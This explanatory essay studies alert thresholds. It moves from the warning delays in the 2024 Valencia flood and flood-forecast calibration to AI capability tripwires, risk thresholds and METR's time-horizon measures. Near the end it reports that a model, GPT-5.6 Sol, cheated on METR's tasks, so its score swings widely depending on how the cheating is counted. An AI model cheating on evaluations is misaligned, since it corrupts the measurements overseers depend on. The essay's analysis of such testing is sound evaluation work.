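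The flow figure in the 18:43 email was only three minutes old, the freshest for the Poyo that day, but the warning was very late. According to Levante-EMV's *Una técnica de la CHJ declara ante la jueza de la dana*, the flow was by then ten times the highest level at which CHJ has to give a warning, so it must have passed that level soon after 17:00. The operator noticed the rise about 75 minutes later and sent the email after another 25. The phone alert went out 88 minutes after the email. A system needs to record both the age of a reading and the detection delay, because a reading can be fresh even when detection is slow.

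The doubling formula shows how hard it is to warn people near such a sensor. The limit here is the midday flow of 264 m³/s. The delays are 5 minutes for the reading, 25 for validation, 13 for the decision (the time it took at midday) and an assumed 60 for people to reach safety. For the total of 103 minutes, the formula gives a trigger of 22 m³/s, which is below the 28.7 m³/s that CHJ reported as a falling flow at 16:13. Removing the validation stage raises the trigger only to 41 m³/s. A flow alert from this sensor could not have given people nearby an hour to act without frequent false alarms, so they needed a warning based on rain.

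People further downstream had more time. Infobae's *La jueza de la dana asegura que Pradas y Argüeso podrían haber evitado muertes* (2026) quotes the investigating judge as writing that a message telling people to go to upper floors could have saved lives in La Torre, a district of Valencia where some victims died in garages, if it had gone out before 20:57. The 18:43 email came more than two hours before that time. Even the 20:11 alert came 46 minutes before it, but the judge found that the alert's wording didn't warn people of the real danger of, for example, going down to a garage.

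### Who should have acted

The national and regional governments blame each other. MITECO's *Datos disponibles proporcionados por la Confederación Hidrográfica del Júcar durante la DANA* (2024) argues that basin authorities measure rivers while regional emergency services decide whether to warn the public. The ministry points out that the coordination centre issued an alert at midday but no new one when the flow returned to the same level at 17:30.

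The regional government replied that CHJ had imposed an "information blackout" by sending no flow figure for the Poyo between 16:13 and 18:43. Bartual Bardisa (2024) reports in *The Generalitat maintains that the emails sent by the CHJ…* that the government argued emergency staff couldn't tell from Chiva's rain figures how much water would come down the ravine. The government believes CHJ should have assessed the flood risk itself instead of only sending emails.

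The regional government and MITECO disagree about whether the midday alert was still in force. The regional government says CHJ's emails about the falling flow cancelled the flow warning, while MITECO insists that the emails only reported measurements and cancelled nothing. An alert needs a rule for switching it off and someone responsible for applying it.

In June 2026 the operator who validated the flow data testified in court that CHJ's control room gets a message when a flow passes certain levels, but staff have to validate the figure first because the data often contain errors. She and a hydrologist also had 25 rain gauges to watch, so they weren't monitoring the Poyo constantly. She noticed the rise during a routine sweep, and sending a notice usually took 25 minutes. An internal rule from 2015 required staff to email the coordination centre rather than phone it. She wasn't surprised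 that nobody from the centre called, because anyone could see the same data on CHJ's website.

CHJ's water commissioner, Cristina Solà, also gave evidence. The 18:43 email arrived during a break in the crisis meeting, and she didn't mention the figure when the meeting resumed at 19:00 because she assumed the others had it. "Now maybe I wouldn't have trusted them," she told the judge, according to Levante-EMV's *La comisaria de la CHJ justifica el 'silencio' en el Cecopi*. Solà recalled that the Poyo had come up in the meeting, but two other witnesses recalled in September 2026 that it hadn't, according to OKDIARIO's *La juez de la DANA pierde los papeles con dos testigos*, an article hostile to the judge. One of them believed the 20:11 phone alert was about the risk of a dam failing at Forata, on another river. If so, nobody was responding to the Poyo email, and the 88 minutes between it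 and the alert don't measure a response time.

Both sides have a good argument. The flow passed CHJ's highest warning level soon after 17:00, but CHJ sent no flow warning for more than an hour and a half. However, the coordination centre had other evidence. CHJ's system sent it seven automatic emails about heavy rain at Chiva and the Poyo between 16:26 and 18:28, and Marco (2026), in *Emergencias tramitó un aluvión de avisos*, describes some thirty police alerts about flooding in Chiva in barely an hour. Each organisation took the other's silence to mean that nothing needed attention.

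In January 2026 a provincial court refused to close the case against Salomé Pradas, who had been the regional minister in charge of the emergency. She had argued that nobody told the crisis meeting about the rise in the Poyo. Levante-EMV's *La Audiencia de Valencia rechaza el archivo definitivo de la causa* (2026) adds that the court again declined to make CHJ's president a suspect. In March the regional high court unanimously declined to investigate the former regional president, Carlos Mazón, mainly because he didn't have the specific legal duty that the offence requires, according to RTVE's *El Tribunal Superior valenciano rechaza investigar a Mazón* (2026). In October the investigating judge wrote of clear signs that Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, could have prevented the deaths in La Torre. The investigation was still open at the end of November 2026, when the judge added the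 police radio recordings to the case.

A new national flood directive, published in Spain's official gazette (BOE, *Resolución de 23 de abril de 2026*, 2026), replaces one from 1994. Basin authorities and regional emergency services must now agree on warning thresholds that reflect the damage a given flow or level would do. Each basin needs a protocol that defines three thresholds and explains how to send warnings. The regions still declare the alerts, but the basin authority and the regional emergency service must stay in continuous contact until the event is over. The CHJ operator testified that the coordination centre now phones often.

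Phone calls also fail. MITECO's log for the day of the flood lists five calls between the weather service and regional emergency staff on which someone couldn't hear. At 18:09 and 18:10 the weather service called two numbers to say that it had extended a red warning, and nobody answered. A caller who gets no confirmation needs another way to reach someone.

### What to do when the data stop

After 16:13 the coordination centre couldn't tell from its inbox whether the Poyo was still low or nobody had checked it. The email system seemed to be working, since Gobierno de España's *Respuesta del Gobierno*, a written reply to a member of parliament, lists three emails about flows in other rivers during the gap in emails about the Poyo. To interpret such a gap, the recipient needs to know when the next message from each sensor is due.

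The simplest safeguard is to give each reading an expiry time. A reading stops being useful when the true state could already be too close to the limit for the remaining stages to finish in time:

useful life = *d* × log₂(limit ÷ reading) − remaining delay

The 15:50 reading of 28.7 m³/s had a useful life of about 20 minutes, given a limit of 264 m³/s and 73 minutes for decision and response. It therefore expired at 16:10, three minutes before CHJ emailed it. This calculation uses a doubling time that nobody knew until later, but an office could estimate one from past floods. Rombeek and colleagues cite a study with data on 38 flash floods in the Poyo between 1989 and 2007.

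A cruder rule would also have helped. The longest gap between Poyo emails earlier that day was 95 minutes. If the coordination centre had phoned CHJ as soon as a gap exceeded that, it would have called at 17:48, which was 55 minutes before the email arrived.

A *heartbeat* is a message that a sensor sends at fixed intervals even when nothing has changed. If the flood office's gauge sends one every 15 minutes and 1% of messages get lost at random, an alarm set to go off after one missing message would go off falsely about once a day. Waiting for two missing messages in a row reduces that to about once in 100 days but delays the alarm by another 15 minutes. The heartbeat has to come from the sensor itself, because a message from the office's computer would show only that the computer is running.

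Gauges are more likely to fail during a flood. CHJ lost six river gauges during the storm. The one at Requena, on the river Magro, sent its last reading at 13:15, when the flow was 98 m³/s. Before 19:00 the Magro was flowing into the Forata reservoir, downstream, at about 2,000 m³/s, so anyone still relying on the Requena reading would have underestimated the flow by a factor of about 20. The former head of CHJ's water police testified that nobody told him any gauge had failed and that he found out the next day, according to El Español's *El exjefe de Policía de Aguas afirma que la CHJ no ordenó ninguna vigilancia* (2026).

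Silence can therefore be evidence of danger. Suppose the flood office's gauge stops reporting on 0.2% of dry days and 10% of flood days, which gives silence a likelihood ratio of 50. If 1% of days end in a flood, silence raises the chance of a flood to about 34%. This is far above the office's 5% threshold, so the office should warn even without other information.

A broken sensor may also keep sending numbers. Rombeek and colleagues studied 245 rain gauges that residents had connected to the internet. They discarded 15 for irregular transmission and five that were probably reporting zero rain when it was raining. Another gauge, near the river Magro, showed only zeros after 16:15, possibly because it had tipped over. A false zero is more dangerous than a gap because it can be mistaken for dry weather. Some gauges lost their connection and later sent all the missed rain at once, stamped with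 the time of reconnection, so it looked like a sudden downpour. The researchers could often recognise power cuts because the same stations had stopped reporting air pressure too.

The office can detect a frozen sensor by looking for runs of identical readings. If the noise on its gauge has a standard deviation of 0.10 m and the display rounds to the nearest centimetre, two successive readings on a steady river match about 3% of the time. An alarm on four identical readings in a row would detect a frozen gauge within an hour and raise a false alarm about once a year. In calm weather, there may be no waves to move the reading, so the office would need a longer run.

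A stronger test compares the sensor's reading with the expected value. When the gauge stuck at Buncefield, the pipeline was adding at least 9% of the tank's capacity every hour, so the level should have risen by about 1.5% of capacity in ten minutes. An alarm that compared the gauge's reading with the pipeline's flow could have sounded at about 03:15, more than two hours before the petrol overflowed.

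Someone also has to decide in advance what value to assume when readings stop. Keeping the last value is the worst choice when danger can develop quickly. A plant that can stop cheaply may treat a lost signal as an alarm. Where false alarms do more harm, the office can assume that the river keeps rising at the fastest plausible rate. If the last reading was 3.0 m and the river could be rising by 0.5 m an hour, it might reach 3.87 m in 104 minutes. The decision and the response take up to 80 minutes, so the office should warn 24 minutes after the last reading unless a new reading arrives.

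### Automatic or validated alerts

On the day of the Valencia flood, rain alerts went out automatically, but a technician had to validate flow figures before they were sent. Gobierno de España's reply confirms that this was the normal procedure. Validation is useful because users stop paying attention to a sensor that often sends false alarms. But it also delays every true alert, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how the harm from those delays compares with the harm from false alarms.

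Suppose a flow sensor wrongly passes its threshold 20 times a year and correctly passes it twice, roughly as often as the cited study recorded flash floods in the Poyo. Take *C* and *L* from the cost-loss rule, and let *f* be the share of the avoidable loss that a response can no longer prevent once a technician has checked the reading. Sending every alert automatically costs 20*C* a year in false alarms. Validating them costs 2*fL* in late responses, if the technician never makes a mistake. Automatic alerts are therefore better when:

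*C* ÷ *L* < *f* ÷ 10

If a 25-minute check loses a fifth of the benefit, automatic alerts are better whenever the response costs less than 2% of the avoidable loss. A message to a duty officer almost always costs less than that, but an evacuation order often doesn't. It therefore makes sense to send the raw figure to emergency staff at once, marked as unchecked, and to validate it before warning the public.

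Valencia also shows the limits of automatic alerts. The rain emails were prompt, but they didn't lead to a new alert for the Poyo. All seven reported that rain had passed one of two fixed thresholds, 30 mm in an hour or 50 mm in four hours, even as the hourly figure at Chiva rose from 37 mm to 75 mm. The validated flow email was unmistakable, but it didn't produce a quick warning either. An automatic flow email would have arrived at about the time the crisis meeting was due to start, instead of during its break. That might have changed the discussion, but there isn't enough evidence to tell.

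A computer can do part of the validation by comparing two signals. A sudden jump in flow is much more credible after heavy rain upstream than on a dry day, when it may be a sensor fault. When the flow passed CHJ's highest warning level soon after 17:00, rain at both Chiva and the Poyo sensor had already passed its thresholds. A system that skipped the human check when rain and flow agreed could have sent the warning more than an hour and a half earlier.

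For the remaining cases, the system can hold each alert for, say, five minutes and then send it unless the technician has rejected it. The alert still goes out if the technician is busy with 25 other gauges.

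## Alerting on a forecast instead of a reading

The Poyo ravine rose too fast for any flow reading to give people nearby an hour's warning without frequent false alarms. A forecast can give more lead time because it estimates the river level before the water arrives. But its error is larger than a flow reading's and usually grows with lead time, because small errors in the weather data grow and more of the relevant rain has yet to fall.

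Suppose the flood office's forecasts are right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 m two hours ahead, 0.30 m six hours ahead and 0.60 m a day ahead. To warn at a 10% chance that the river will reach the top of the 4.00 m embankment, it should issue the warning when the forecast level is 3.81 m two hours ahead, 3.62 m six hours ahead or 3.23 m a day ahead. If the river is going to peak at a harmless 3.5 m, the chance of a needless warning is 2% two hours ahead, 35% six hours ahead and 67% a day ahead.

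Early forecasts of real disasters can look weak for the same reason. *Using ensemble reforecasts to generate flood thresholds for improved global flood forecasting*, by Zsoter, Prudhomme and colleagues, shows a Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS) forecast for Mozambique from 9 March 2019, before cyclone Idai. It gave a 10–15% chance that a river near the coast would, around 18–21 March, pass a level with a 5% chance of being exceeded in any year. An office that waited for a 50% chance would not have acted on this forecast.

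### Getting a probability from a forecast

One way to get a probability is to feed each run of a weather ensemble into a river model and count the share of runs in which the river passes the limit. *EFAS meteorological inputs and flood notifications*, a 2024 set of slides by Casado Rodríguez, lists the forecasts that the European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) combines: a 51-run ensemble, a finer 20-run ensemble that extends only five and a half days ahead, and two single forecasts. The spread between the runs reflects uncertainty about the weather, but not errors in the river model, which all the runs share.

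Another way is to measure the errors in past forecasts against what the river then did, and use them to put a range around each new forecast. This covers every source of error that affected past forecasts, including the river model. But it assumes that errors in the next flood will resemble those in the record, and most of the record comes from ordinary days.

### The White Cart Water study

Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, tested this kind of statistical correction on the White Cart Water, a river that flows through southern Glasgow. The catchment above the gauge at Overlee covers 106 square kilometres and responds to rain in about three hours. Damage begins when the gauge reads 1.5 m.

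They re-ran the Scottish flood forecasting system on past data. They used *quantile regression* on data from 1991 to 1996 to learn how observed levels had differed from forecast ones. This method fits a separate relation for each percentage from 1 to 99. For a given forecast, the 90% relation, for example, gives the level that the river should stay below nine times out of ten. Together, the relations turn any forecast level into a probability of passing 1.5 m. In one forecast from February 1998, the chance of passing 1.5 m six hours later was 20%, and the river did pass it.

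Verkade and Werner then tested the method on four forecasts a day from April 1996 to February 2007, with lead times of up to six hours. This gave 15,872 forecasts at each lead time. At the three-hour lead time, the river was above 1.5 m in 15 of those cases. A rule that warned whenever a single-value forecast was above 1.5 m caught only six of them.

To compare the rules, they used relative economic value. They set zero at the cost of never warning, since floods on this river are so rare that always warning would be far more expensive for almost anyone. With *r* as the cost-loss ratio:

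value = [hits − *r* × (hits + false alarms)] ÷ [floods × (1 − *r*)]

The numerator is the loss avoided minus the cost of all the responses, and the denominator is the same figure for a perfect forecast. For a 10% rule and a cost-loss ratio of 0.2, the numerator is 15 − 0.2 × 32 = 8.6 and the denominator is 15 × 0.8 = 12, which gives a value of 0.72. The table applies the formula to Verkade and Werner's counts for three hours ahead.

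| Rule for warning | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Value at *r* = 0.05 | Value at *r* = 0.2 | Value at *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast level above 1.5 m | 6 | 9 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability of 10% or more | 15 | 0 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| 20% or more | 13 | 2 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 30% or more | 13 | 2 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| 50% or more | 11 | 4 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
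| 70% or more | 6 | 9 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The 10% rule is worth more than twice as much as the single-value rule to someone whose response costs 5% of the loss it avoids. If the response costs half of that loss, the rule is worse than having no warnings, because its 17 false alarms cost more than its hits save.

The cost-loss rule says the best probability threshold equals the cost-loss ratio, but in the table the 30% rule is best at ratios of both 0.2 and 0.5. At 0.2, it beats the 20% rule by a single false alarm. At 0.5, its lead over the 50% rule comes from three forecasts with probabilities between 30% and 50%, two of which preceded high water. There may have been fewer than 15 separate floods, since one flood can last through several forecasts. With so few events, these differences are too small to justify departing from the cost-loss threshold.

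The 70% rule gives the same counts as the single-value rule. This suggests that the single forecasts tended to be too low near the flood level, because unbiased forecasts should behave more like the 50% rule. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting this bias. Verkade and Werner calculated each probability from the forecast level alone, so at a fixed lead time a 10% rule is equivalent to alerting at a lower forecast level. They acknowledge that lowering the trigger directly might bring the same benefits. With the probabilities, forecasters can find the right trigger for each user's cost-loss ratio without trying every possible trigger.

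### The longest lead time is not always the best

Verkade and Werner also estimated how much household flood damage people could prevent with different amounts of notice. Without warnings, floods would cost an average of about £395,000 a year. The next table shows the yearly savings from perfect forecasts if responding cost nothing, then the savings from the actual single-value forecasts when *r* is 0.2, calculated with their formula.

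| Hours ahead | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Saving, perfect forecasts | Saving, actual forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | £7,800 | £5,200 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 2 | £10,100 | £5,500 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 | £10,600 | £3,100 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 2 | £35,200 | £13,100 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 2 | £44,800 | £19,200 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 | £44,800 | £12,500 |

Verkade and Werner found that five hours of notice was best for cost-loss ratios up to about 0.8. A sixth hour makes the forecast worse without letting people save anything more. At higher ratios, one hour was best because the one-hour forecasts produced no false alarms.

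The exact figure of five hours is unreliable. The five-hour forecasts did better than the three-hour ones, which Verkade and Werner attribute to the small number of events. A more serious problem is that they ran the river model with the rain that actually fell, including rain after the forecast time, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. They argue that this affects single-value and probability forecasts equally, which is a fair defence of that comparison but not of the result on lead time. On a river that responds in about three hours, future rain matters most for forecasts four to six hours ahead, so real forecasts would probably lose the most accuracy there, and the best lead time in practice could be shorter than five hours.

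Duque Yaguache (2020), in *A Monte Carlo Simulation Study of the Factors Influencing the Performance*, also found a best lead time that balanced time to act against forecast quality. The study simulated large numbers of floods and forecasts, which avoids the shortage of real events. An office can also use more than one lead time. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* uses an idealised case to show that an early, uncertain forecast can be valuable if people take a first action based on it and use a later, better forecast to decide on the second. For example, the office could put a volunteer crew on standby two days ahead at a 10% chance of a flood, and send it out only if the chance is high six hours ahead.

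### How many forecasts must agree

With an ensemble, the probability threshold is the share of runs that must pass the limit. *Defining critical thresholds for ensemble flood forecasting and warning* used 18 months of ten-day forecasts for 208 French catchments to examine whether the best number of runs to require, out of 51, depended on the catchment, the lead time and the flow threshold. If it depends on the catchment, a single national number will be too strict for some rivers and too lenient for others. But 18 months contain few floods on any one river, so a number fitted to each river separately could mostly reflect chance.

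An office can also require successive forecasts to agree before it issues an alert, much like an on-delay for a noisy gauge. Bartholmes, Thielen and colleagues (2009), in *The european flood alert system EFAS*, tested this on 25 months of European forecasts. False alerts fell by up to 70% when two forecasts in a row had to predict high water. Hits hardly changed for single-run forecasts, but they fell for ensemble forecasts when only a few runs had to predict high water.

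Successive forecasts help because the older one still contains information. When at least 20 of the 51 runs in the previous forecast had passed the alert level, the chance of a hit three days ahead was about 30%, whether one run or 25 passed it in the latest forecast. Under a stricter rule that required 35 runs to pass the level in two successive forecasts, however, the ensemble missed about as many events as the single forecasts, which missed more than half. Bartholmes and colleagues scored the forecasts against flows simulated from observed weather, so their results leave out errors that the forecasts and the simulation shared.

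Waiting for forecasts to agree also reduces lead time. Casado Rodríguez, Carton De Wiart and colleagues (2023), in *A skill assessment of the European Flood Awareness System notifications*, describe an EFAS rule that required three consecutive forecasts to give at least a 30% chance of passing the five-year flow, plus agreement from a single forecast. A river passes its five-year flow once in five years on average. EFAS issues forecasts twice a day, so the third comes 24 hours after the first. Casado Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether this condition was worth keeping, using 1,327 flood events from the model's two-year record.

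EFAS has since changed the rule. In its notes for the 2024 version, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) describes a new total probability that combines all the weather forecasts. Its user guide for the February 2026 version requires at least a 50% total probability of passing the five-year flow, with the event starting two to seven days ahead in a catchment of more than 1,000 square kilometres. The guide lists no condition on consecutive forecasts. EFAS sends one formal notification per event, after which the national authority has to follow the forecasts itself.

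Under the cost-loss rule, a 50% threshold suits a response that costs half the loss it avoids. Reading an email and checking a forecast takes very little effort compared with the loss it could help avoid, so 50% looks high for a first notice. Casado Rodríguez says that formal notifications are more likely to miss a flood than to raise a false alarm, which is consistent with a high threshold. But people might stop reading notices from a service that covers a continent if it sent too many weak ones, and duty officers can send informal notifications about events that don't meet all the conditions. EFAS uses a lower threshold of 30% for flash floods in small catchments less than two days ahead.

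Too few outcomes have been recorded to tell whether 50% is right. In a master's thesis on EFAS, Barbieri (2026) reports that authorities sent feedback on only 23% of formal notifications, and that about 65% of those matched observed floods. The share for all notifications could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the others matched a flood, to 92%, if all of them did.

### Thresholds from the model's own climate

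A river model can get the size of a flood wrong and still show that the flow is unusually high. Suppose the true five-year flow is 200 m³/s, but the model's flows are always 20% too low. The model then forecasts a true flow of 210 m³/s as 168 m³/s, which is below an alert threshold of 200 m³/s. But if the office runs the same model on decades of past weather, it finds that the model's own five-year flow is 160 m³/s. With that as the threshold, the forecast of 168 m³/s is high enough for the office to issue the alert.

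EFAS sets its thresholds this way, using a simulation of 1990 to 2023 that its staff repeat before each major release. Casado Rodríguez notes that the thresholds contain errors from the model but that the notification system remains valid. This works as long as the forecast has the same bias as the historical run.

That condition often fails at long lead times. Zsoter and colleagues used *reforecasts* (forecasts re-run for past dates) to calculate separate GloFAS thresholds for each lead time at 5,665 places. For a flow with a 10% chance of being exceeded in a year, the thresholds one day ahead differed by less than 5% from those of the historical run. Thirty days ahead, they differed by more than 50% over large parts of the world. *Range-dependent thresholds for global flood early warning* found that a constant threshold was consistent over the whole 30-day forecast in only 30% to 40% of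 the river network. Zsoter and colleagues recommend using thresholds from the historical run for the first few days only, and thresholds that vary with lead time after that.

These thresholds require a long record of past forecasts from the same model, which new models often lack. For this reason, *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026), which presents a machine-learning river model, didn't calculate return periods from the model's own reforecasts. It also points out that a flow with a high return period doesn't necessarily cause a flood. A town with a 4.0 m embankment still has to find out which model flow corresponds to water reaching the top of the embankment.

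### Calibration

The cost-loss rule needs trustworthy probabilities, which forecasters call *calibrated*. Verkade and Werner didn't check calibration, but subtracting one rule's counts from another's gives a rough test of their three-hour forecasts.

| Forecast probability | Forecasts | Followed by high water | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 15,840 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% to 30% | 13 | 2 | 15% |
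| 30% to 60% | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 60% or more | 10 | 8 | 80% |

The shares rise with the forecast probability and are reasonably close to it, though only 32 forecasts were above 10%. The EFAS forecasts of 2005 to 2007 were less well calibrated. Bartholmes and colleagues found that when all 51 runs passed the alert level, the event happened only 80% of the time. When 48 runs (94%) passed it, the event happened less than 60% of the time.

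This kind of overconfidence usually means that the ensemble runs are too similar. Suppose the flood office's six-hour forecast has a true error of 0.30 m but the runs spread by only 0.15 m. If the office wants to act at a 5% chance of reaching 4.00 m, it will wait until the average forecast is 3.75 m. The true chance is by then about 20%, so the office acts too late and misses floods. A user who waits for a 95% chance will act when the average forecast is 4.25 m, but the true chance is then only about 80%, so the user gets more false alarms than expected.

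A forecast that is well calibrated on ordinary days may not be in floods. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) checks extremes separately, in two ways. The first check compares the forecast probability of exceeding a high threshold with how often that happens. The second compares how far events were forecast to exceed the threshold with how far they did. The first check matters most for an alert with one threshold, but an office with several warning levels needs both.

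If an office has enough past events, it can replace each stated probability with the frequency observed after similar forecasts. It can also keep the stated probabilities and choose the threshold that would have worked best on those events. Duque Yaguache found that a threshold tuned this way still worked well when the simulated forecasts had errors in their average or spread. *Probabilistic early warning of flash floods using Monte Carlo simulation* (2025) compared a single-value rule with a tuned threshold. With the tuned threshold, false alarms fell from 37 to 19, and the critical success index (hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms) rose from 0.41 to 0.58. A tuned threshold suits only the model and lead time it was tuned on, so the office has to retune it after an upgrade.

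### Machine-learning forecasts

Machine-learning models can be overconfident too. *Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (2026) describes a model that produces 20 possible flood maps. The probability of flooding at each point is the share of maps that show more than 0.15 m of water there. Most points were near 0% or 100%, with only a narrow uncertain band at the edge of the flood. The paper finds the ensemble more confident than its errors justify and warns against reading its values as calibrated probabilities. The maps can still show where the flood's edge is uncertain, but an alert set to trigger at 10% wouldn't correspond to a 10% risk of flooding.

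River models trained only on reconstructed past weather often do worse with real forecasts, whose errors differ, a problem similar to the one in the White Cart study. Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026), in *AIFL*, therefore trained a global river model on 40 years of reconstructed weather and then on real weather forecasts from 2016 to 2019. This worked better than training on the forecasts alone. Their model produces a single value, so an office would still need a statistical correction to get a probability.

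*Hapi* (2026) compares a new neural network with GloFAS on alert thresholds at 72 hours ahead. At the five-year level, the network's detection rate was 10.6 percentage points higher, and the share of its alerts that were real was 19.1 points higher. At the 100-year level, the gains were 6.7 and 8.1 points, but the network still detected 21% of floods, and 79% of its alerts were false. GloFAS detected about 14%, and about 87% of its alerts were false. At 24 hours, the network detected fewer of the rarest floods than a forecast that assumed the river would stay as it was.

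In a thesis, Barbieri applied machine learning to the decision to send a notification instead of to the forecast. Barbieri trained a neural network on EFAS forecasts and measured flows at four Dutch stations. The network did better than an imitation of the 50% rule at lead times of two to four days. The result is promising, but four stations in one country are too few to justify replacing a rule used across Europe.

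A live trial in Bangladesh shows a risk in using a forecast to switch off alerts. *HaorFloodAlert* (2026) reports the results for 26 May to 5 June 2026. The system gave a high-risk alert one day before the river rose to within 23 cm of the danger level, and another about three days before it came within 6 cm. Both alerts were useful warnings of rising water, but the river never reached the danger level, so the trial provides little evidence of how well the system detects actual floods. On 28 May the forecast probability fell to 4.4% while the water was still high, because the model predicted less rain and the river fell more slowly than predicted. An office could avoid an early all-clear by keeping the alert on until both the forecast and the gauge have fallen below their switch-off values.

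## AI capability tripwires and uncertain test results

A flood forecaster learns within days whether the river reached the forecast level, but AI developers rarely get such a check because they hope the events they worry about, such as a major cyberattack or a man-made epidemic, never happen. They rely instead on *tripwires*, which are results specified in advance that oblige them to take a stated action.

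An AI developer describes a dangerous ability in words, runs tests that stand in for it, and promises to act if a model has it. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity in two ways. One is to find and build working *zero-day exploits* (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about) of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human help. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. A model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development and before release.

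This limit has no number. Experts can disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a system "hardened", and the wording doesn't determine which test score corresponds to the limit.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two limits for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. One of its limits on AI research does include a number. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a model line reaches that limit when AI's help with research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. Anthropic still has to decide how to measure progress.

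### Where to put the limit

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls the dangerous ability itself the tripwire. He proposes six:

- helping a non-expert to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion far more effective for each dollar spent
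- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it

Karnofsky chose abilities that might appear fairly soon and that someone could plausibly use to do enormous damage. His rough standard is a real possibility of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards must also be difficult to put in place, because a developer should adopt quick and cheap ones as soon as the risk seems at all plausible, without waiting for a tripwire. In principle, he wants the safeguards to prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications, which is the cost-loss rule without the figures.

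Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue for using numerical risk limits to decide which AI abilities are too dangerous. A *risk threshold* states how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. An AI developer would start from a threshold like this, model how an ability could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high. The developer can then test for that level, called the *capability threshold*.

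Suppose a regulator will accept an AI model that raises the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by one percentage point. If five groups try each year, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI, the model can add up to 0.2 points to each group's chance. The capability threshold is then a threefold increase in a group's chance of success, or a threefold *uplift*. If fifty groups try, the threshold is a 1.2-fold uplift.

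Nobody knows the number of groups, so the calculation can't settle where the limit should be. Koessler and colleagues accept that AI risk estimates are highly unreliable, and they warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. The exercise is still useful because it stops a company from deciding what risk is acceptable after it has seen the test results. It also exposes guesses, such as the number of groups, that regulators can then challenge. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the acceptable risk.

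### Easy tests and limit evals

Many tests are much easier than the ability in question, so failing one is more informative than passing it. A model that can't answer exam questions about pathogens almost certainly can't guide an amateur through making a weapon, but a model that answers them correctly may still be unable to do so.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass an easy test 99% of the time, and a harmless one 60% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, a fail lowers the chance of danger to 0.3%, but a pass raises it only to 15%. As models improve, harmless ones will pass more often. Once they pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at about 10% and hardly any model fails, so the test no longer provides useful evidence.

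Karnofsky's answer is the *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that a developer could in principle run. In one example, the model has to guide an amateur through a safe task that is as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Developers can then design cheaper tests of the skills that the limit eval requires, and run the limit eval only on models that pass them. A model that passes the limit eval might still not be dangerous in the real world, but no harder test would be available, so Karnofsky suggests that the developer assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

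### How a test can misstate a capability

METR, a nonprofit, publishes one of the best-known measures of AI capability, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured as the time a skilled human needs. METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The table shows METR's estimates for three models from 2026, with 95% intervals.

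| Model and method | Time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier estimate | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected estimate | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
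| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

The intervals are wide partly because the tests contain too few long tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that David Rein of METR stressed how noisy the Opus 4.6 estimate was. Any small test has this problem. A model that solves 10 of 20 tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 70% on similar tasks.

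Opus 4.6 also solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the test can't measure how much more it could do. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the 55-hour upper end for Mythos Preview is not a reliable upper limit. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the tasks seem too easy only because METR(s) 50% success rate is a low standard, and that they can still measure plenty of progress at 80% or 95%. Whether 50% is too low depends on the danger. An attacker who succeeds 10% of the time but can try 20 times without being caught has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Marcus's demand for reliability is more reasonable for an attack that allows only one attempt.

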